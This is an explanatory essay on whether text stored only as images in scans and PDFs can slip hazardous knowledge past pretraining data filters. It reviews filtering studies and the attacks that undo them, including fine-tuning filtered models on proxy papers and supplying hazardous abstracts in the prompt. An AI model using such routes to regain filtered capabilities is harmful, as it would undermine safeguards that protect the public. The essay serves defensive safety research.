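# Text that exists only as pixels, and whether it carries filtered knowledge into AI models

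## Text as characters, text as pixels, and the argument about leakage

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. During pretraining, the model goes through a huge body of data and learns to predict each next piece from the pieces before it. In text, each piece is a token, a short word or a fragment of a longer one, which software replaces with a number before the model processes it. Later stages mostly shape how the model answers, so the finished model tends to lack knowledge of subjects missing from its pretraining data.

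Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model with a text filter, a program that reads training documents as character strings and removes the unwanted ones. A hazard filter is a text filter aimed at knowledge that could help cause mass harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched training documents for keywords linked to biological weapons, in some runs passed the suspicious ones to a classifier, and trained models on what remained. But scanned books, photographed slides, screenshots and many PDF files store their words as pixels, which people can read but a text filter cannot. If a model can learn from those pixels, it might still pick up knowledge that the filter removed.

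### What a PDF page is made of

A harmless example is a page from a 1970s water pump maintenance manual that someone scanned and posted on the web as a PDF. It has instructions for replacing the shaft seal, a table of bolt torques and a cutaway drawing, and any mechanic could work from it.

Software has a harder time, because a PDF is a set of drawing commands and not a text file. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), an account of how the company built a training corpus from web PDFs, describes the commands as instructions to put a glyph (the drawn shape of a character) in one place, a line in another and an image in a third. The format guarantees only that the page looks right on any screen or printer. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for turning PDFs into plain text, prints the commands behind its own title. They place a letter "o" in a bold font at about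 25 points at given coordinates, then an "l" a little further to the right, then an "m". The file doesn't have to mark where a paragraph ends or which column comes first. According to *Working with content streams*, in the manual for pikepdf, a programming library for editing PDFs, the commands also refer to characters by font and glyph number, and the format allows a font to come without any table linking those numbers to letters.

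Still, most PDFs began as digital documents, and a program can usually recover the words from those. The machine-readable characters in a PDF are called its text layer. A program can copy them without processing an image of the page, and a reader uses them when selecting a sentence with the mouse. Illinois State University suggests trying to select text as a test. If the cursor only draws a box and won't highlight individual words, the PDF is probably an image.

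The pump page fails that test. The pikepdf documentation shows a typical fragment of a page, with four commands that save the drawing settings, set a position and size, draw the object named Image1, and restore the settings. A plain scan has little more than this, so the file contains a picture of the page and no characters.

### Five routes into a model

If a company gathering training data finds the file, one of five things can happen to the page. Filtering depends on whether the page's words exist as a character string at any stage.

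Route (a) is the parser, a program that copies out the text layer and estimates the reading order. Parsing takes little compute, and Hugging Face puts its speed at more than ten pages a second on a single processor core. The output is a character string, which a hazard filter can check before training starts. The pump page has no text layer, so a parser extracts nothing from it. This route works only for pages that began as digital text and for scans to which someone has added a text layer.

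Route (b) uses optical character recognition, or OCR, which converts pictures of typed or handwritten words into a transcript, a string of characters that a computer can search and copy. Older OCR programs matched letter shapes; many newer ones are vision-language models, which take a picture of the page and write out what is on it. Hugging Face could not afford to run such a model on all of its roughly 1.29 billion PDFs, so it trained a small classifier to sort them. About 918.5 million files went to the parser and 368.8 million to OCR. The transcripts then joined the parsed text, and from that point a filter can process a scanned manual just as it would a typed web page. Hugging Face's filters at this stage looked for spam and, for a smaller edition of the corpus, for educational value. None looked for hazards, but a hazard filter could run at the same point. The price gives a large developer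 little excuse to skip transcription, since Poznanski and colleagues put the cost of their tool at under $190 per million pages.

In route (c) the model receives the page as a picture, together with some text. A vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Each vector is called a visual token and represents a small patch of the image. Patches don't follow word boundaries, and one may cover half a letter or several letters. A page takes up about 1,000 visual tokens at the resolution that Poznanski and colleagues used. The accompanying text may be a caption, a question with its answer, or a full transcript. In interleaved data, it is the text that came before and after the picture in the original document.

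Route (c) does give a filter some text to check, but that text may not include the words on the page. If the training exercise is to transcribe the page, the answer contains every word on it, and a filter that checks the answers can remove the exercise. If the text is a caption such as "scanned page from a pump manual", the filter can check only a few words about the page and none of the words on it. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists captioning, matching images with texts, and OCR exercises among the usual ways of using images in training, so both situations arise.

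Zhang and colleagues' own method is an instance of route (d), where the page image is what the model learns to predict. A vision encoder turns the page into visual tokens, the software discards the blank patches, and the model learns to predict each visual token from those before it, much as it would predict the next word. The method uses no captions or transcripts, so the text never exists as a character string. They did have parsed text for the same PDFs, but only to train a text model for comparison. A developer using the method by itself would have to transcribe every page before a filter could check it, and would lose some of the convenience that makes the method attractive. The same PDFs came to about 20 billion visual tokens and about 80 billion text tokens.

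In route (e), which probably accounts for a large number of scans, the page never reaches the model. Common Crawl, the public web archive Hugging Face worked from, cuts off files above a size limit, which was one megabyte until 2025. High-resolution images can push a PDF over the limit. In one 2023 crawl, 25.6% of PDFs were left incomplete, against about 2% of ordinary web pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million truncated files again and ended up with 137 million it could use. About 14% of the files it then sent to OCR failed, against about 1% of those it sent to the parser. A scan can also be lost if the classifier mistakes it for digital text and sends it to a program that finds no characters in it. Simple quality rules can remove scans too. When Poznanski and colleagues chose web PDFs to train their OCR model, they discarded any whose extracted text was too short, which would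 exclude the pump page. They added scanned books separately.

### What counts as pixel-only text

Pixel-only text means words that are visible in an image or scan but that the file doesn't also store as machine-readable characters. The pump page is a clear case. Less clear cases show that the term applies to particular words rather than whole files.

The most common awkward case is a scan with a hidden OCR layer. Libraries and offices often run software over their scans to make them searchable. OCRmyPDF's *Introduction* describes how this free program makes a picture of each page, runs OCR on it and puts the recognised words back into the original PDF. The page looks the same because the software writes the words in an invisible mode. They are still real text, and UniDoc's *How to add an invisible text layer for search* explains that search, selection and extraction all find them. Sometimes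 the words become visible. Sherlock (2018), in *Scanned PDF shows hidden text*, attributed one such fault in the office program LibreOffice to its failure to support the invisible mode.

Such a scan is therefore not pixel-only. A parser can extract its text by route (a) and pass it to the filter, though the text may be incomplete or wrong. According to OCRmyPDF, its recognition engine cannot read handwriting, sometimes reports gibberish as text and may join lines across two columns. If a mechanic wrote "use the longer bolts here" in the margin of the pump page, the text layer would contain the printed text, but the note would still be pixel-only.

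A slide with typed bullet points and a pasted screenshot also falls on both sides, because only the bullets are stored as characters. This mixture is worse for a filter than a plain scan. A parser returns an empty string for the pump page, which at least shows that something is missing, but it returns a few tidy lines for the slide, so nothing looks wrong. In a text-only corpus, the words in the screenshot are lost. But if the developer also gives the model a picture of the slide, by route (c), the filter may approve the slide based on its bullets, and the model will still receive the words in the screenshot.

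Words in a photograph are not pixel-only if the caption repeats them. Suppose a web page shows the metal rating plate of the pump, and the caption gives the plate's full wording. The image file holds no characters, but the document does, so a filter that reads the caption reads everything on the plate. If the caption said only "rating plate, rear view", the plate's wording would be pixel-only.

Some digital PDFs cause the same problem for text filters even though they fall outside the definition of pixel-only text. If a PDF's font lacks the table that maps glyph numbers to letters, a parser may extract nonsense even though the page contains no image of text. As with pixel-only text, the fix is to render the page as an image and run OCR on it.

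### The argument

If the pump manual were instead one that a hazard filter is meant to remove, the worry about leakage could be stated as an argument with five premises.

1. Some technical text of concern exists only as pixels.
2. Page images of that text reach training without anyone transcribing and screening them.
3. Training on these images teaches the model what the words say.
4. The model can use that knowledge to answer a typed question.
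5. There is enough of it to undo what the text filter achieved.

The conclusion that hazard filtering can fail because of text the filter never checked depends on all five premises. If any one is false, text in pixels does not cause this kind of harm.

The first premise can hold even if a typed copy exists somewhere, because what matters is the copy that reaches the model. A textbook may be on the web both as typed text and as a scan, and a filter that removes the typed version does nothing about the scan, though a developer who has caught the typed version could in principle use it to look for scans of the same book.

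Pages that take route (b) fail premise 2 whenever the developer runs the hazard filter over the transcripts, and pages that take route (e) fail it because they never reach training. Route (a) is already excluded, since a page with a sound text layer is not pixel-only. The argument therefore depends on routes (c) and (d). A similar but separate case would arise if a developer transcribed a large collection of scans after the filter had run and added the transcripts unscreened. Hazardous text would then enter the training data as ordinary characters, and the remedy would be to run the filter again.

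Premise 3 can be true while premise 4 is false. A model might learn from page images what manuals look like, with their columns, numbered steps and tables, but learn little of what any one manual says. Or it might learn the content in a form it can use when a user shows it a similar page but not when the user types a question, which is how someone who wanted to misuse a model would most likely ask. Premise 4 depends on cross-modal transfer, which is the use of something learned from images to answer a typed question.

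The last premise is about quantity, and the filtering experiments give at least a rough scale for it. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models withstood deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The figure does not carry over directly, because their models were small and retraining a finished model is not the same as mixing pages into its pretraining data. But it does suggest that a few stray scans would not be enough to give a model the filtered knowledge.

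## What a text filter reads and what it achieves

The figure of 300 million tokens comes from the most detailed public test of a hazard filter. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch on the same data with and without filtering, so they could trace differences in knowledge to the removed documents. Two other studies help in judging the results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

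### How a filter decides

O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's examples of what to remove from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public benchmark. Its makers had collected 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons and 66,360 on general biology. The papers close to weapons contain what the field calls proxy knowledge, facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but that a person would probably need before going on to anything dangerous.

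The team used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then used it again to keep only the terms that indicated biological risk on their own. Because some terms are common throughout biology, the team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The finished blocklist has 6,178 terms. Checking a document against it is a plain string search, which takes little enough compute to run on every document in a large corpus.

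The filter keeps any document with fewer than two listed terms and marks the rest as suspicious. (In one sentence the team puts the cut-off at more than two terms, but elsewhere they write "two or more".) Of about 410 million documents in the main training corpus, 91.58% passed without further checks. A developer can discard all the suspicious documents or send them to a classifier that keeps the harmless ones.

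The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model for analysing text, that the team fine-tuned (trained further) on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them proxy documents. The most reliable labels came with the WMDP papers, but a classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in another form. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web documents. ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the main corpus. Running both stages over all the data added less than 1% to the computation for training.

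The filter keeps a document by default, which is the design feature that matters most for text in pixels. The scanned pump page and the slide with a pasted screenshot would pass because the filter finds no listed terms in them. A short caption will usually pass too, since a dozen words seldom contain two listed terms, even when they describe the page accurately. OCR errors can also hide terms from a string search.

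Chen and colleagues ran a classifier over every document, without using a word list as a first stage. They had no labelled data, so they took a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals, prompted it with hazardous benchmark questions, and used its answers as examples of harmful documents. Answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions were the harmless examples. Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, sorted these documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Sonnet cost too much to run over a whole corpus, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

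When the researchers added Sonnet as a second step after the small model, the resulting filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers. For the same reason, a filter that works on clean web text may not work on captions or rough transcripts.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to avoid discarding a whole document because of one paragraph. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the words on both sides of each token,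 because a word such as "virus" could belong to medicine or computing. The filter can either mask a medical token, so that the model still processes it as context but doesn't learn to predict it, or replace it with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford's counts show how unevenly a subject spreads through a corpus. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but a document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Short passages can also matter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. A few legible sentences in a photograph could in principle teach a model something too, if it learns from text in images as it does from text stored as characters.

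### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, an English web corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens in a final phase that the team calls annealing. Half of the final phase was more web text, and the rest was mainly academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer examples. One model had no filter. For the "strong" filter, the team discarded every document that the blocklist marked in either phase. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their data.

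To measure proxy knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the full set, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

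| Model | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Answers rated separately, 1,076 questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | none | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

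When the model rated each answer separately, the strong filter reduced its performance to chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models stayed nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because models can learn tricks for choosing between options. General performance hardly suffered, although the strongly filtered model scored nearly two points lower on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Filtering might also have lowered the proxy scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more such questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

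The unfiltered model had limited knowledge. The team trained it only until it passed 50% on the full benchmark, and OLMo 2, an open model of similar size, scores 58% on the 868 questions where the unfiltered model scored 43%. In another experiment, the team added false biology documents to the training data, expecting this to reduce the models' knowledge, but scores on the proxy tests often rose. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. So a small rise in such a score is weak evidence that a model has learned facts, whether the new data is text or page images.

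Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each ±0.4 points. They describe this as a 33% reduction because accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The same calculation for the 868 questions in the table gives reductions of about 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak filter. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, and Anthropic's unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Scores on ordinary science, code and prose didn't drop significantly.

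Rathi and Radford report much larger effects, measured in another way. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. An unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used for their largest model with medical tokens removed, and about one thirtieth of that used for their largest model with whole documents removed. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, while their results in subjects far from medicine didn't change.

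Filtering out a dangerous subject does not necessarily stop a model from learning to recognise and refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused other requests. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering out toxic language may do more to weaken a model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and were easier to mislead with a few examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from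 a small part of the training data, and works poorly for general tendencies.

### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone can retrain a model whose developer has published its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning their models on two passes through the WMDP proxy papers, which took about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters). The benchmark's questions come from the same body of papers, so the training data closely matched the test. They report that every model improved, but that the filtered ones remained noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. By contrast, a model protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text, returned to the baseline after a small amount of retraining. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text undid much of that protection, but it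 did not affect the filtered models' proxy scores.

The team puts the advantage of filtering over methods that remove knowledge from a finished model at more than a factor of ten. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a different method of this kind and found a much smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. To bring their largest model back to the unfiltered level, an attacker needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after the other method, compared with 13 times as many after token removal. They used a different subject, smaller models and another measure of recovery, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the benefit of document filtering depends heavily on the setting.

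O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtered models resist tampering, not that they are robust to it, and they don't expect a filtered model to withstand training on unlimited amounts of good data. An attacker who can manage a hundred training steps can probably manage several thousand. The researchers place more hope in the difficulty of collecting the data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If a model learned from hazardous pages that leaked into pretraining as images, an attacker would have less data to collect. Chen and colleagues leave tests of retraining to future work.

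### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of proxy papers. The filtered models answered at close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but every defence failed when the team both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

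The leakage argument doesn't cover cases where a user uploads a photograph of a page and asks about it. The page is then in the prompt, and screening the training images, however carefully, could not have prevented that.

The team adds that this weakness could be useful when a developer keeps the model on its own servers. The developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted researchers the same model with access to a database of sensitive papers. The weakness has no such benefit if the model is published, though the team points out that anyone who can find hazardous text with a search tool could read it without the model.

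### Errors that a filter can absorb

None of the filters was very accurate. On labelled test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it marked were false alarms. The full pipeline removed a report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament, both of which mention the COVID-19 pandemic. The team didn't measure accuracy on the training corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from the near-chance scores that the filter caught enough. That inference is reasonable for their models, but it doesn't extend to documents whose text never reached the filter.

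Rathi and Radford studied errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, but it then removed far more text, including a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, although aggressive filtering reduced performance across the board. Token-level classifiers coped better with poor training labels than document-level ones. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

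Lowering a filter's threshold removes documents that scored just under the old one, but it can't catch words in an untranscribed image, because they have no score. Random errors are also a poor model of what would go wrong with scans. They scatter small mistakes through the corpus, while a developer who doesn't transcribe scans would miss entire manuals and textbooks. Rathi and Radford worry that very large models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that get past a filter, a concern that applies to both cases. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion.

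### What the training data contained

All these filters work on character strings. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. keep or remove whole documents, while Rathi and Radford decide token by token.

O'Brien and colleagues describe DCLM as an English web corpus and take their academic papers from Pes2o, a collection based on the Semantic Scholar index. They mention no images and no step for transcribing scans. Any text on the web pages that someone had already transcribed would have reached the filter as ordinary characters. The academic part probably contained few complete papers. Its 31 million documents total 11.45 billion tokens, an average of under 370 each, which is roughly the length of an abstract, and the two samples that the team prints are abstracts. Publishers and indexes often hold an abstract as typed text even when the paper is a scan. We can therefore learn little from the experiment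 about technical detail deep inside full papers, where scanned pages would matter most.

Chen and colleagues don't name the sources of the model's pretraining dataset, and they don't mention images or scans. They propose better classifiers, other ways of finding harmful examples and tests of retraining. Rathi and Radford trained text-only models on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web text. They discuss limits related to labels, model size and the lack of good tests, but don't mention images.

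O'Brien and colleagues come closest to identifying the gap. They list as a limitation that they studied only "unimodal" (text-only) models, and they note that real biological risk may involve abilities that WMDP-Bio doesn't test, such as multimodal reasoning. Their suggestions for future work include training larger and multimodal models on filtered data. They don't discuss whether the images in a multimodal model's training data might contain the text that the filter removed.

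## How much technical text exists only as an image

The leakage argument assumes that some technical text of concern exists only as pixels. A single scanned manual without a text layer makes that true, but the argument also depends on how much such text there is. The best evidence comes from people who build text corpora from PDFs and have to decide which files need OCR. Their counts cover every subject and are mostly of files, so estimating the amount of technical text from them takes several steps.

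### Files that need OCR

Hugging Face sent 368.8 million of its 1.29 billion web PDFs to OCR, or about 29%, but the share of scans is probably much lower. According to the dataset's documentation, Hugging Face used a classifier to decide which files needed OCR, but only for files that Common Crawl had stored whole. The 131.0 million files that Common Crawl had cut short, and that Hugging Face downloaded again, all went to OCR, even if they had a good text layer. Without them, 237.8 million of 1,156.3 million files went to OCR, or about 21%.

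The classifier also sent many typed files to OCR. It predicts whether a parser could extract a file's text, using features of eight random pages and of the whole file. On held-out labelled files, it had an F1 score of 0.71 for the files that need OCR. A classifier could get that score by finding 87% of those files with 60% of its flags correct, for example, or with 71% on both measures. Hugging Face then accepted more false alarms by setting the threshold to catch as many scans as its GPU budget allowed.

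The team's hand-assigned labels are better evidence. Of 1,388 files that Common Crawl had stored complete, 144 (10.4%) needed OCR. Of 232 that it had truncated, 83 (35.8%) did, probably because scans are more likely to exceed the size limit. Applying both rates to the pool gives about 167 million files that need OCR, or 13%. If that is right, at least about half of the complete files that the classifier sent to OCR didn't need it.

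Hugging Face describes the labelled files only as a subset of its PDFs, so these rates may not hold for the rest if the subset wasn't chosen at random. Even if it was, sampling error could shift the 10.4% by about 1.5 percentage points either way and the 35.8% by about six. A file may also need OCR without being a scan, for instance because of a faulty font.

In *CCpdf*, Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues (2023) built a corpus of 1.1 million files in 11 languages from a 2022 crawl, and labelled 967 PDFs by hand. They classed 175 (18.1%) as scans and 471 (48.7%) as digital documents that need no OCR. The other 321 (33.2%) were also digital documents but needed OCR, generally because some of their words were inside pictures.

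That last group includes trivial cases. Turski and colleagues also wrote a simple rule for spotting files that need no OCR, and all 15 files it misclassified had a logo containing words in the background. The labels don't separate documents in which only the company's name is an image from documents that contain whole pasted tables or screenshots, so the 33.2% includes both.

The 18.1% isn't a rate for the whole web either, and the team warns against generalising its statistics to the whole internet. To get a varied corpus, they downloaded at most three files per language from any web domain, or one for English, and limited the number of files in the most common languages. Some of the scans presumably have a hidden OCR layer, so they don't count as pixel-only.

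### Counting files and counting text

None of these rates accounts for document length. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, recalculated the usual statistics of a PDF corpus, weighting each file by the amount of text in it. The corpus was 7.9 million PDFs from Common Crawl's July and August 2021 crawl. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had assembled the collection and downloaded the truncated files again in full (Wyatt, 2023, *New large-scale PDF corpus now publicly available*).

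Foppiano compares two measures of how much of a corpus a group of files makes up. Document share is the group's percentage of the corpus's files, and token share is its percentage of the corpus's tokens. For example, if a corpus consists of nine one-page leaflets of 300 tokens each and one pump manual of 27,300 tokens, the manual's document share is 10% and its token share is 91%.

Text is distributed almost as unevenly across real PDFs. In Foppiano's corpus, 46.2% of files have three pages or fewer, and they hold 6.46% of the text. Files of more than 50 pages make up 5% of the corpus and hold 53.5% of the text. Among files with any text, the longest 3% hold half of it. A filter or router that makes mistakes on a few long files can therefore lose much of the text and still have a low error rate per file.

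Token share can't measure text that exists only as pixels, though. Foppiano's token counts come from a parser called Tika, run with OCR switched off, so pixel-only text counts as zero tokens, however much of it there is. If the pump manual in the example is a scan without a text layer, the corpus appears to hold 2,700 tokens, all of them in the leaflets.

In Foppiano's data, Tika found no tokens in 8.1% of files, or about 640,000. Most are probably scans, but some may be drawings or photographs without words, or files that Tika couldn't process. However, a scan with a typed cover sheet or a machine-printed stamp counts as a file with text, even if 200 pages of images follow. So 8.1% is a reasonable low estimate of the share of files that are scans without a text layer, though not a strict minimum.

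Pages would be a fairer unit, since a scanned page counts as much as a typed one. Foppiano checked his results against page counts from a separate tool and found almost the same concentration, with 54.3% of all pages in files of more than 50 pages. But he didn't report how many pages the files without tokens had, which would have been close to a direct measure of pixel-only text.

| What was counted | Files examined | Share | Why the share of pixel-only files may differ |
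|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to OCR, all files (Hugging Face) | 1.29 billion | 28.6% | Includes every truncated file |
| Sent to OCR, complete files only (Hugging Face) | 1.16 billion | 20.6% | The threshold favours false alarms |
| Labelled as needing OCR, complete files (Hugging Face) | 1,388 | 10.4% | Leaves out most large files |
| Labelled as needing OCR, truncated files (Hugging Face) | 232 | 35.8% | Covers mostly large files |
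| Scans (Turski and colleagues) | 967 | 18.1% | Few files per website, and some scans may have a text layer |
| Digital documents needing OCR (Turski and colleagues) | 967 | 33.2% | Includes files with only a logo |
| No extractable text (Foppiano) | 7.9 million | 8.1% | Includes files without words, leaves out partly scanned ones |

### Text that the crawl never stored

Common Crawl used to keep only the first mebibyte (slightly more than a megabyte) of each file. Foppiano found that this limit cut short 23% of the files in his corpus, and that those files held 63% of the text. This is not evidence about scans. Tika had counted that text in the complete files, so all of it came from text layers.

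To find out how much of it a developer could still recover, Foppiano cut the affected files at the old limit again and ran two parsers on the fragments. PyMuPDF recovered 11.4% of the text and PDFium 1.4%. Anyone who worked directly from the crawl with these parsers would therefore have lost between 55% and 62% of all the text in the corpus. OCR doesn't help, because software can draw a page only if the fragment contains the commands for it, and then a parser can extract the text too. The remedy is to download the file again from the original website, if it is still there. In 2025 Common Crawl raised its limit to five mebibytes. Foppiano calculates that the new limit would still truncate 5.9% of the files, which hold 30% of the text.

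A truncated PDF and a scan can look identical to a developer, because a parser can return no text for either. PyMuPDF opened 98.9% of the truncated fragments but found no text in 72.4% of them. A developer who treated every empty result in the raw crawl as a scan could count up to a sixth of all PDFs as scans when they were typed documents with their ends missing.

Truncation also removes real scans. If the roughly 166 million truncated files that Hugging Face couldn't recover needed OCR as often as those in the labelled sample, around 60 million of them held text that a parser couldn't extract.

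### Research papers

A corpus of PDFs is mostly non-technical. Hugging Face found that the websites supplying the most text included government and legal publishers and a sizable group of scientific ones, but also a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records. The leakage argument depends on whether the technical part is more or less likely than the rest to exist only as images.

Recent research papers are less likely to exist only as images. Many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists write in TeX, a typesetting system that normally produces PDFs with a text layer. Foppiano used metadata to identify the software behind each file and found that TeX accounted for 1.66% of files and 4.05% of tokens, which implies about 10,000 tokens per TeX file, compared with an average of 4,100 across all files. Both TeX shares are minimums because he couldn't classify the metadata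 of 8% of files, and they don't include the work of the many scholars who write in Word. A text filter can therefore probably read a paper from the last twenty years, except for its photographs and some of its diagrams.

PDFs hold a good deal of research that web pages don't. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev et al., 2026) processed 26 crawls of German university websites, made between 2012 and 2025. PDFs made up 9% of the finished documents and 27% of the tokens. A language model classed about two thirds of the PDFs as academic research. The same model gave that label to only 11% of the German-language documents in Hugging Face's PDF corpus, but those documents held 32% of the tokens (42.6 billion of roughly 134.5 billion). Research papers are long, so counting files greatly understates their share of the text.

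Idahl and colleagues ran OCR on all 15 million distinct PDFs without first separating the scans, so their work doesn't show what share of university documents are scans. It does bear on whether the same text exists elsewhere in typed form. They searched other corpora for near-copies of their German-language PDFs by comparing overlapping runs of five words. About 16% had a possible match in Hugging Face's PDF corpus, and only 3% had one in FineWeb2, a much larger corpus of web pages.

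*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-trillion-token collection of openly licensed text that draws heavily on large sets of PDFs. The collection shares less than 2% of its pages with the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2. Langlais and colleagues note that an ordinary web crawl tends to pick up a scientific paper's abstract from a web page, while the paper itself is in a PDF. The academic part of the data that O'Brien and colleagues filtered was probably mostly abstracts too.

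The knowledge in these PDFs may be common despite the low overlap. FineWeb2 covers only part of the web, so it could have left out a page with a typed copy. The comparison also detects only shared wording. A textbook chapter on pump seals may have no copy anywhere, while dozens of typed web pages explain the same facts in other words. If a filter removes those pages, though, an unchecked scan could be the only source left.

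### Theses, reports and patents

Older technical documents are more likely to exist as scans because their authors produced them on paper. They include many theses, government reports, equipment manuals and patents. None of the PDF studies reports its scan rate by document type or date, so the proportion of scans within any one type can only be inferred.

The sample records that Hugging Face prints from its corpus give an idea of what goes through OCR. They include a 1975 ordinance from South West Africa (now Namibia) and a short manual for cinema projection equipment, much like the pump manual. Common Crawl had stored both files whole, so the classifier sent them to OCR. It also sent an American design patent for a display screen, filed in January 2016, which shows that recent documents can circulate as page images too.

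Patents are also the clearest example of scans with typed counterparts. Patent offices publish recent patents as searchable text, so a developer who filters typed patents can usually find the matching images by patent number. The searchable text of much older patents normally began as OCR of the printed page, and its quality depends on the print. Theses and agency reports are not handled as consistently. A university may hold a typed file of a recent thesis but, for one from 1975, only a photographed copy and a typed abstract in the catalogue.

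Technical drawings are another gap. Turski and colleagues found that most PDFs in their corpus with little extractable text were rich in graphics, such as technical drawings and infographics. A drawing may have only a few dozen words, but these can be the dimensions, materials and tolerances an engineer needs, so token counts greatly understate the value of such pages.

### Digitised library books

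Books account for the most scanned pages, but their text is the least likely to exist only as pixels. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the books that Harvard Library digitised with Google from 2006 onwards. The collection lists 1,075,899 volumes, with 394 million scanned pages. Google had already run OCR on the pages, and the transcripts came with the images.

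The team counted 71,335 volumes with fewer than 100 tokens of text, but 71,015 of these had no scanned pages either, mostly because the team couldn't retrieve them. That leaves an estimated 320 volumes, out of a million, with page images and no usable transcript, and some of those contain no meaningful text. Nearly every scanned book therefore has a transcript, though it may be a poor one.

Cargnelutti and colleagues published the text of the 983,004 volumes that they believe to be in the public domain, about 242 billion tokens, but postponed releasing the page images, which they share with researchers on request. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) reports that this text makes up 97.7% of the training data for TypewriterLM, a language model of English before 1913, and is a source for talkie-1930, which stops at 1930. The team's own cleaned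 edition has 217 billion tokens. Because models receive these books as text rather than images, a filter can check them.

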